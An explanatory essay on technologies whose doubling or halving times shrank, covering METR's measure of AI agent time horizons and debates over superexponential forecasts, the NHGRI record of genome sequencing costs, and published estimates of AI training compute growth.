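# Technology metrics whose doubling times shrank, and what happened next

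## Doubling times, agent task lengths and four possible outcomes

Engineers and economists often track a technology by a single number, such as the cost of reading a human genome or the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Many of these numbers grow exponentially for decades, doubling in roughly the same span of time. Occasionally the doubling time has shrunk, so that a quantity that used to double every two years came to double every year or faster. Forecasters who expect AI systems to improve faster and faster cite these episodes as precedents. Whether the precedents support them depends on what happened to each doubling time after it shrank.

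### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If the quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 60% a year gives 0.693 / 0.470, or a doubling about every 1.5 years. Two measurements serve as well as a growth rate: divide the time between them by the number of doublings, which is ln(later value / earlier value) / ln 2. A tenfold rise over five years is 3.3 doublings, so it too works out at one every 1.5 years. For a falling cost the equivalent is the halving time. A price that drops 30% a year halves in about 1.9 years.

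On an ordinary chart, exponential growth curves upward ever more steeply, and the early years look flat whatever happened in them. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it appears on this scale as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that curves upward means the doubling time is shrinking.

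The table shows four shapes of growth, all starting from 1.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential, always finite | Hyperbolic | Piecewise exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | 6 | 128 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,040 | infinite | 512 |

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. In the table's example, the yearly multiplier rises from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on, which cuts the doubling time from twelve months in the first year to just over four in the sixth. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's hyperbolic column follows 6/(6 − t), with t in years. It starts as the slowest of the four, taking three years to double, but the next doubling takes eighteen months and the one after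 that takes nine. At year six the formula divides by zero. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop being accurate some time before that date.

Piecewise exponential growth consists of two or more exponential stretches with different doubling times, joined at break dates. In the table, the break comes at year three, when the doubling time drops from twelve months to six and stays there. A smooth curve fitted across such a break will show acceleration, even though the growth rate was constant on each side. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox interprets the best-known chart of AI progress as a fast trend followed by a faster one that began in 2024.

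Names like "linear" can mislead because analysts often take logarithms before fitting a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of agent task lengths, so a "linear" trend in that paper means the task length itself grows exponentially.

### The time horizon of AI agents

The forecasters' claim is about the time horizon of AI agents, a measure that METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, introduced in 2025. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a job in many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

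Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, asks for a financial testing program to run thirty times faster. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length t. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

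probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can complete several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results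 on the rest. The human times are based on people who are new to the job. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

### The claim that each doubling comes sooner

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in response that the trend should be superexponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the one before. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the same 10% rule in its model of when AI would outdo the best human programmers. Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave a 10% probability to the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

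Ten per cent sounds mild. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months, the next 6.3, the next 5.67, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is a geometric series:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Months elapsed at its end | Size relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6.3 | 13.3 | 4 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 24.1 | 16 |
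| 10th | 2.7 | 45.6 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 61.5 | about 1 million |
| 30th | 0.3 | 67.0 | about 1 billion |

The 10% rule therefore gives hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite 70 months after the start. With a constant doubling time of seven months, task length would double ten times in those 70 months, from one hour to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time human work. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, task length would grow about 150-fold over the same period. After two years, though, the three rules give roughly 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold growth, which can be hard to tell apart when measurements are noisy.

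An infinite time horizon means that an agent reaches the stated success rate on tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence able to do whatever human experts can do, at that success rate, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If anyone ever builds such a system, time horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this argument comes close to begging the question. Someone who trusts the exponential trend could just as well conclude that the present path does not lead to such a system.

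*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* adds an objection based on how errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each step. Its chance of finishing a task falls to one half at about 693 steps, and halving the error rate only doubles that number. In this model, the horizon stays finite as long as any chance of a fatal mistake remains, and steady improvement in reliability produces ordinary exponential growth.

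Kokotajlo also argues that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can complete a one-year project probably needs few new skills to complete a two-year one, whereas moving from an hour's work to a day's may require planning and error correction that short tasks don't. If AI developers add missing skills at a steady rate, later doublings should take less time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) partly tested this argument in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and comparing this with how long the tasks took humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose nearly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The skills argument does not predict this easy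 stretch among short tasks. It may still hold for projects of months or years, but in 2026 METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

People disagree about how much weight the idea deserves. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to the existing horizon measurements. A reply from the forecasting side largely accepted his reading of the data and relied on the conceptual arguments instead. The choice greatly affects the forecasts. In a later model from the AI Futures Project, the group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, a parameter d sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, with values below 1 meaning easier. Changing d from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

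The record of agent time horizons is short, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that curves with very different forecasts fit it about equally well. People therefore look to technologies with longer records, which show what happened after an acceleration.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

After a doubling time shrinks, four outcomes are possible. It can keep shrinking, settle at a value shorter than the original, return to roughly the original, or become longer than the original.

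Assigning a case to one of the four outcomes requires its doubling time before the break, at its shortest, and over at least several years afterwards. For example, a quantity might have doubled every 24 months before its break and every 12 months at its fastest.

| Doubling time in the years afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 months, then 8, then 6 | Kept shortening |
| Steady at 12 to 15 months | Settled |
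| About 24 months | Returned |
| 36 months | Fell behind |

Waiting several years guards against one-off jumps. If a quantity that doubles every three years also jumps twofold overnight, its doubling time measured over that year will be nine months. Measured over the next year, it will be three years again, because the underlying rate never changed. A series that began accelerating only a year or two ago therefore has no outcome yet.

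All four labels describe growth rates, so a technology can grow more slowly than its old trend and still stay above it for a long time. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, then every year for four years, then only every three years. At the end of the four fast years, it is four times what the old trend would have given, and that lead takes another twelve years to disappear.

### Inputs, costs and capabilities

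The precedents measure different things. Some track an input, such as money spent or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model). Others track a cost, such as the price of a unit of computing, and a few track a capability, or what the finished product can do. The time horizon is a capability measure.

Inputs can grow faster simply because somebody decides to spend more. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years while spending doubles every year, total compute doubles every eight months. Once spending stops growing, the doubling time returns to two years, even though the technology is still improving at the same rate. Costs are harder to change by decision, but prices also move with competition and profit margins, and a price alone doesn't reflect improvements in the product. Economists account for those improvements by calculating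 a quality-adjusted price.

Capability measures depend on a scale that someone had to construct. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision steepened the trend even though the models had not changed. Some choices matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, even where the horizons themselves moved much more. The choice of tasks matters more as tasks get longer. METR (2026) warned in a separate January note that for horizons of months or years, different reasonable ways of extending the task set could produce quite different trends. An acceleration in money or prices is thus at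 best an analogy for one in capability, and a weak one if a budget drove the acceleration.

### Which cases people remember

People remember dramatic growth in a technology. A metric that doubled every three years for half a century seldom comes up in arguments about acceleration, and neither does one that sped up slightly and slowed down again, so any collection of famous accelerations overstates how often doubling times shrink. It can also give a false picture of what happened next. Anyone who picks a series for its fastest few years has probably picked some years that were fast by luck, and a return to ordinary luck will look like a slowdown. Forecasters who choose cases because the acceleration lasted introduce the opposite bias. The share of remembered cases that ended in each of the four ways is therefore a poor estimate of the odds for a new case.

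## Genome sequencing in an official cost record

The best known of these longer records gives the cost of reading a human genome, which is roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of DNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funds genome research at the US National Institutes of Health, compiled the record from the accounts of laboratories it paid. The cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022. For about four years in the middle of that period, it halved four times as often as before, and then the fall slowed sharply.

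### How NHGRI calculated the cost

NHGRI wanted the figures to manage its own programme. From 2001, the large laboratories it funded, called sequencing centres, reported their spending and output every six months, and later every quarter. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the centres counted labour, administration, utilities, chemicals, initial data processing, the submission of data to public databases, a share of their institutions' overheads, and the purchase price of machines, spread over three years. They left out quality control, the development of new methods, the management of individual projects, computer equipment and any later analysis, such as assembling a genome or finding its variants. *The real cost of sequencing* argues that analysis makes up a rising share of the real expense, so its omission has become more important.

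Few of the early figures come from human genomes. The centres spent much of the 2000s on other species, among them the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin, and human DNA became the majority of their output only in 2009. NHGRI therefore took the average cost of a megabase (one million bases) of raw sequence from any organism and worked out what a human genome would cost at that rate:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

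Coverage is the average number of times a laboratory reads each base. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software joins the fragments where they overlap, so one pass is not enough. Shorter fragments need more coverage, and NHGRI set a coverage value for each type of machine.

| Machine type | Period in the record | Fragment length (bases) | Assumed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger, with capillaries | September 2001 to October 2007 | 500–600 | 6 |
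| 454 | January 2008 only | 300–400 | 10 |
| Illumina and SOLiD | From April 2008 | 75–150 | 30 |

In October 2005, for example, a megabase cost $766.73. Multiplying by 3,000 and by 6 gives $13.8 million for a genome. The dog genome, which is about the same size and was published that year, cost about $30 million. The team that sequenced it had worked for a long time and paid the higher prices of earlier years, whereas each NHGRI figure covers a single reporting period.

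### Three halving times

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, includes the full table of costs. The table divides naturally at October 2007, when costs from Sanger machines were last reported, and at October 2011, when the steep fall ended.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95,263,072 | $7,147,571 | 13-fold | 19.5 months |
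| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7,147,571 | $7,743 | 923-fold | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 15-fold | 2.7 years |

NHGRI did not adjust these costs for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023). Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would make only a small difference, shortening the first halving time to about 18.5 months and the last to about 2.5 years.

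Another reason for some caution about the final figures is that the last two quarters show exactly the same cost and output, about two million megabases each, so they may be one report split in half. Each quarter's output is enough for only 23 human genomes at thirtyfold coverage, compared with some 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019, when the centres produced 1.6 billion megabases. Ending the calculation at any other quarter from 2020 onwards gives a halving time between 2.3 and 2.9 years, so the thin data at the end don't change the result much.

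The fast period looks different when divided into single years.

| Twelve months to | Fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 21-fold | 2.7 months |
| October 2009 | 4.9-fold | 5.3 months |
| October 2010 | 2.4-fold | 9.4 months |
| October 2011 | 3.8-fold | 6.3 months |

The halving time dropped abruptly at the break, and the cost fell by far the fastest in the first year after it. The halving time then lengthened unevenly until the cost decline stalled. If the improvement had been superexponential, the halving time would have shrunk from one row to the next.

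Prices outside NHGRI's programme confirm that the fall was real. According to *Genomic sequencing in clinical trials*, the commercial price of a whole genome fell tenfold, from more than $50,000 in 2009 to less than $5,000 in 2011. NHGRI's cost also fell tenfold between July 2009 and July 2011. The commercial prices were about half of NHGRI's costs throughout.

### The move to parallel machines

The break has a clear cause. Until the end of 2007, the centres' figures came from Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s. A Sanger reaction makes many copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases, and the machine reads the sequence by sorting the copies by length in a thin tube called a capillary. Each capillary handles one fragment at a time.

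The machines that replaced it read millions of fragments at once. In those made by the British company Solexa, fragments stick to a surface and multiply into small clusters. The machine then adds fluorescent bases one step at a time and records which colour lights up in each cluster. Illumina, an American company, bought Solexa in 2007. *From early methods for DNA diagnostics to genomes and epigenomes* reports that Sweden's first Solexa machine arrived that year and could read about 1,000 megabases in a run. NHGRI's centres together produced about 30,000 megabases in the quarter to October 2007, equal to roughly thirty runs of that machine.

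The company 454 Life Sciences launched the first parallel machine in about 2005. NHGRI's centres began listing their machine types in the same year, and NHGRI often collected figures on new models before the centres used them in production, but none of those figures entered the cost record until January 2008. New machines take time to work well (the Swedish laboratory needed a while to get any sequence out of its Solexa), and a centre with a production line of Sanger machines had reason to wait. The published cost therefore reflected the old technology for more than two years after parallel machines went on sale, then fell within months by the difference that had built up.

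A rough calculation shows how much this delay steepened the curve. If the centres had adopted parallel machines gradually from October 2005 and reached the same cost in October 2011, the halving time over those six years would have been 6.7 months. That is longer than 4.9 months, and the dramatic fall in the first year would have disappeared. But it is still about a third of the Sanger-era figure, so catching up explains the suddenness of the acceleration better than its size.

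The change of machine also changed what the genome figure measures. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost of a megabase fell 26-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold, because the assumed coverage rose from 6 to 30. A second change made the genome figure fall further. From January 2008 NHGRI assumed re-sequencing, in which software lines up the fragments against a human genome that scientists have already assembled. The Sanger figures had assumed enough data for a draft like the one the Human Genome Project produced without such a guide. That first draft cost about $300 million worldwide, and the record includes none of this in the cost of later genomes, although they all depend on the draft.

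NHGRI acknowledges that sequencing without a known genome would need more than thirtyfold coverage but does not say how much more. If it needed ninetyfold coverage, every cost from April 2008 onwards would triple, and the halving time for 2007 to 2011 would rise from 4.9 months to 5.8. Excluding the Sanger and 454 figures leaves a single definition throughout, and on that basis the cost halved every 5.6 months from April 2008 to October 2011. The change in definition affects the level of the later costs and the trend in the first few months after the change, but costs kept falling fast for more than three years afterwards.

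Spending by NHGRI can't account for it either. Its budget for the sequencing centres fell from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, and a bigger budget would not by itself have lowered the cost per megabase. NHGRI did also pay for the development of new technology, and Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, credit those investments with seeding much of the progress.

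### The stall after 2011

Some researchers expected the fast phase to last longer. In 2012 *Sequencing the Connectome* suggested that commercial pressure might well cut costs by another factor of 100 or more over the next few years, though it acknowledged that the pace could not last for ever. It also overstated that pace, giving a 15-fold improvement each year because it counted January 2008 to July 2011 as two and a half years. The period was three and a half years, and the yearly improvement was about sevenfold. The cost fell 20-fold over the nearly eleven years from July 2011 to May 2022.

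The stall began almost at once. Between April and October 2012, the cost of a genome rose by $717, or 12%, to $6,618. *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* (Grant) reported this as the first increase since the records began, although the cost had also risen by 0.1% in 2005. It rose another 43% between January and October 2014. From October 2011 to April 2015, the halving time was about four years.

Then the cost fell by two thirds in one quarter, from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July. The centres had started using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines designed for sequencing human genomes in bulk. After that the slow decline resumed, with a halving time of about five years up to May 2022. The 2.7-year halving time for the whole period is an average of two slow declines and this one sharp drop, which accounted for about 40% of the halvings.

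Two explanations for the stall appeared early. In *After the gold rush* (2013), Hall, a biologist at the University of Liverpool, argued that the technology had gone as far as it could for the time being. Hall saw no reason to expect another revolution in sequencing methods soon and told colleagues to plan their research around current costs. Rob Carlson, who tracks the biotechnology industry, blamed the market in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), arguing that Illumina now did so much of the world's sequencing that it effectively set the price. Competition still pushed the company to improve its machines, he wrote, but it had little reason to pass on the savings until a serious rival threatened its market share.

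The 2015 drop does not fully fit either account. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the X Ten's chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gains came from running many instruments in parallel. Sequencing with mature chemistry could therefore still become three times cheaper at least once. Illumina also offered that saving without facing a strong competitor, though Carlson had acknowledged that Illumina's newly announced machines might lower prices substantially.

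The evidence for market power is stronger for the rest of the period. NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the rival 454 and SOLiD machines at the start of 2013. Illumina raised its prices that year, and the cost in NHGRI's record rose 17% between January and April. *Séquençage d'ADN, la fin d'un quasi-monopole ?* (2023) describes a decade in which Illumina faced comparatively little competition after an initial flurry of rivals. Illumina still had an estimated 80% of the world market in September 2022, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022).

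Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022) reported that key Illumina patents would expire that year and that the Chinese manufacturer MGI was about to start selling machines in the United States. A new American company, Ultima Genomics, promised a genome for $100, a fifth of the going rate. Within months Illumina announced a cheaper line of its own, which the geneticist Jay Shendure described to Axios as its "response to the competition". Cheaper sequencing had evidently been possible, at least for a company under pressure to offer it. But the trade publication GEN reported that Ultima had also developed new chemistry and a new way of handling fluids, with almost $600 million of investment. Technology improved and competition increased together in 2022, so the episode doesn't show what effect either would have had alone.

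### The $100 genome

Since 2022, most cost figures in circulation have been manufacturers' prices. The table lists the prices companies advertised, or observers expected them to charge, for sequencing a human genome at about thirtyfold coverage.

| Company and product | When | Price per genome |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima, UG 100 | 2022 | $100 |
| Illumina, NovaSeq X | 2022 | $200 |
| Ultima, Solaris chemistry | 2025 | $80 |
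| Element, VITARI | Early 2026 | $100 |
| Complete Genomics, CoolMPS 600 | Early 2026 | $100 |
| Roche, Axelios 1 | Early 2026 | $150 |
| Illumina, new flow cell | Early 2026 | Perhaps $150 |
| Ultima, Solaris 2.0 Max | October 2026 | $60 |

Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* gives the figures for Illumina's NovaSeq X and for Ultima up to 2025. *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) gives those from early 2026, and an announcement by Ultima Genomics (2026) gives the latest. Complete Genomics was for years the American arm of MGI and had built an earlier "$100 genome" machine. It weighed about 3.7 tonnes, according to Future Timeline (2026).

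These prices cover much less than NHGRI's costs did. Roche's $150 is the price of a $2,400 kit divided by the 16 genomes it can sequence. This assumes that a sensor chip is used 20 times, and Roche did not disclose what the chip costs. A laboratory also has to pay for the machine, its staff and its building. *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* lists the machine's price as $689,000. Spreading that over three years, as NHGRI did, gives about $230,000 a year. This would add $115 per genome for a laboratory that sequenced 2,000 a year, which is more than Element's advertised price per genome, and $23 for one that sequenced 10,000.

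Advertised prices have misled people about full costs before. Illumina advertised a $1,000 genome in early 2014, but the cost in NHGRI's record did not fall below $1,000 until February 2019, five years later. Consumer prices are no better a guide to the cost of sequencing, because they also cover handling the sample and reporting the results. Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genomes to the public for $599 in August 2026, ten times Ultima's latest price.

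Large laboratories seem to be saving money. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) reports that Ultima's UG 100 can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of labour to start a run. At that volume, machines and labour add little to the cost of each genome. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes two projects of about 900 human samples each. The first put 15 samples on each wafer, the disc that holds the DNA during a run. The second, from August to October 2025, put 24 on each wafer and matched the cost of a genotyping array, a usually much cheaper test that checks a preselected set of variants.

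Whether this is a second acceleration depends on the starting price. From the going rate of about $500 in mid-2022 to Ultima's $60 in October 2026, the price halved every 17 months, faster than in the Sanger era. But that compares what laboratories were paying with what a manufacturer now advertises, and more than half of the fall came in one step, when Ultima announced its $100 genome. Advertised prices alone fell more slowly. The lowest went from $1,000 in early 2014 to $100 in mid-2022, a halving time of about 2.5 years, and then to $60, a halving time of about six years. An executive told The Scientist, in *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*, that Ultima's first reduction, from $100 to $80, came from getting more output from each run. Ultima Genomics also links its $60 price to a doubling of output.

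If the cost in NHGRI's record had kept halving every 2.7 years after May 2022, it would have reached about $170 by October 2026. Adding a share of machines, labour and overheads to the $60 to $150 for chemicals could easily bring the total to that figure. The new competition has produced a large one-off price cut, much like the one in 2015, but the prices so far are not good evidence that the underlying rate has changed again.

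### Where the halving time ended up

NHGRI, a funder, has recorded full sequencing costs in nearly the same categories for two decades, so the record is hard to distort through discounts or a change in one company's profit margin on chemicals alone. But it is a poor measure of what the money buys. By 2020 laboratories could pay extra for machines that read fragments thousands of bases long, and NHGRI's figure does not reflect the benefit of these longer reads, which make it possible to assemble a new genome without using an existing one as a guide. The figure also does not describe medical use, since some cancer tests need more than ninetyfold coverage. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace it, because buyers now want such different products.

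In the available figures, the halving time of sequencing costs went from 19.5 months to 4.9 months and then to 2.7 years, so costs ended up falling more slowly than before the break. How much more slowly depends partly on the baseline. Costs fell quickly up to April 2004, perhaps partly because NHGRI narrowed its definition from "fully loaded" to "production only" costs around then. From then until October 2007, the last years of Sanger sequencing, the halving time was 2.3 years. Compared with those years, the later rate could be called a rough return to normal, although outside the 2015 jump it was clearly slower.

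Although the cost of sequencing a genome later fell more slowly than it had before October 2007, it stayed well below the old trend. If the cost had kept halving every 19.5 months after that date, a genome would have cost about $14,400 in May 2022, or 27 times the actual figure. If both rates continued, the two costs would not be equal until about 2041.

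## AI training compute in lists of published models

Researchers estimate training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, from what its developers published, because nobody collects records from AI developers as NHGRI did from sequencing laboratories. Lists of these estimates show training compute doubling about every two years until around 2010 and every few months since. In 2018 the best-known list gave a doubling time of 3.4 months for the faster period, while later lists give five to six months.

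### Counting the arithmetic behind a published model

Compute estimates use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI described two ways to count them. The more accurate one starts from the design of the model:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

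A multiply-add is two operations, hence the 2. The 3 covers one run forwards through the model to get an answer and one run backwards to adjust it, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. If a paper gives too little detail for this, the hardware can serve instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs, the graphics chips most developers use to train their models.

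Both methods give nearly the same result for AlexNet, an image-recognition system that drew many researchers to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in 2012. Its developers passed 1.2 million images through it 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and counting the operations gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 33% utilisation.

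Other estimates needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their result by 32 because the production version had used between 10 and 100 times more computation than the version they could measure. They aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three for models since 2012, and a factor of ten for older ones. Such errors matter less for a trend that covers a very large range. If the AlexNet figure were three times too low and the figure at the other end of their list three times too high, the doubling time would rise from 3.4 months to 4.1.

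The estimates cover only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times to choose its settings, but their papers seldom report those runs.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. They ranged from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, published in October 2017. Compute rose 300,000-fold over the five years between them. The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.43 months, according to the original chart caption, which AI Impacts reproduces. At the 18-month doubling time often quoted for computer chips, the increase would have been 12-fold.

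In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its list, going back to 1959. The compute used to train them had doubled about every two years until 2012, so the doubling time had apparently fallen to a seventh of its earlier value.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the rise mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Before 2012, few people trained neural networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most of the listed results used 1 to 8 GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. New training methods then made it worthwhile to use many more, and chips designed for AI also helped. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, though they acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it.

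### The trend after AlphaGo Zero

The trend in OpenAI's chart of training compute stopped almost immediately after 2018. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added the largest models published since then to the chart. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, then one of the largest language models.

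Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a much longer list, of 123 notable systems, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Training compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and, for most models, every 5.7 months after that. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed the results. The researchers found that growth sped up at the break without a jump in the level of compute.

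"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" separates a group of unusually large models that began with the first AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in this group started far above the main trend but doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. To compare its results with OpenAI's, the paper also splits the data at December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.

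| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| All except the large group | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| Large group only (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or training compute for ordinary models kept doubling at the same pace while a few companies with far larger budgets started a separate trend. OpenAI's short list mixed the two groups, and the line fitted to them was steeper than the trend for ordinary models. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-trend reading because it fitted the years after 2017 better and funding for the large models had clearly jumped.

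A weakness of the two-trend reading is that the researchers picked the large models by eye and then looked for a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction, and about a dozen models could reasonably have gone in either group.

Across all models, training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, which is slower than in either half of that period. This is possible only because the trend line for the later years starts at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twenty times lower than the roughly 10²¹ FLOP where the line for the earlier years ends. A handful of very large systems had pulled up the end of the earlier line.

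### Two AlphaGo models at the end of the sample

Two of these systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had an especially strong effect. In the spreadsheet behind the 2022 study, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, has 22 times the compute of any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero, from that October, has twice as much as AlphaGo Master. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. The AlphaGo models were also unusual in using most of their compute to simulate the games that produced their training data.

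An extreme value affects a fitted line most when it lies at one end. Suppose 15 models appear at equal intervals over five years and their compute doubles every six months, except that the last two have 100 times the compute the trend predicts. A least-squares line through all 15 then has a doubling time of 4.2 months. If a later five-year list starts with two such models instead, its line has a doubling time of 10.6 months. Someone comparing the two lists would see a severe slowdown, although every other model stayed on the six-month trend.

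The AlphaGo models came at the end of OpenAI's list, where they made growth in training compute look faster, and at the start of the period Lyzhov examined, where they made it look slower. Among models that set a new record for compute, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 7.2 months before 2016. Afterwards it was 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo models and 7.5 months without them.

Outliers do not explain the whole slowdown. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an update from the same research group with data up to May 2024, tracked models that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared, rather than dividing models into two groups. In data from before GPT-3, the training compute of these top-ten models grew 6.9-fold a year, doubling every 4.3 months. Growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.8 months, even with the two AlphaGo models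 excluded. Including them gave 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. A change from about four months to about six is much milder than the stall Lyzhov described.

Epoch AI tentatively suggested that early deep-learning experiments had used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP and required large, purpose-built clusters.

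The update also tested for hyperbolic growth. For the top ten models, a hyperbolic curve fitted worse than a plain exponential in every resample of the data. For the wider list of notable models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better in 24% of resamples, and the update could not rule out some acceleration there.

### Estimates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for the largest language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is four- to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

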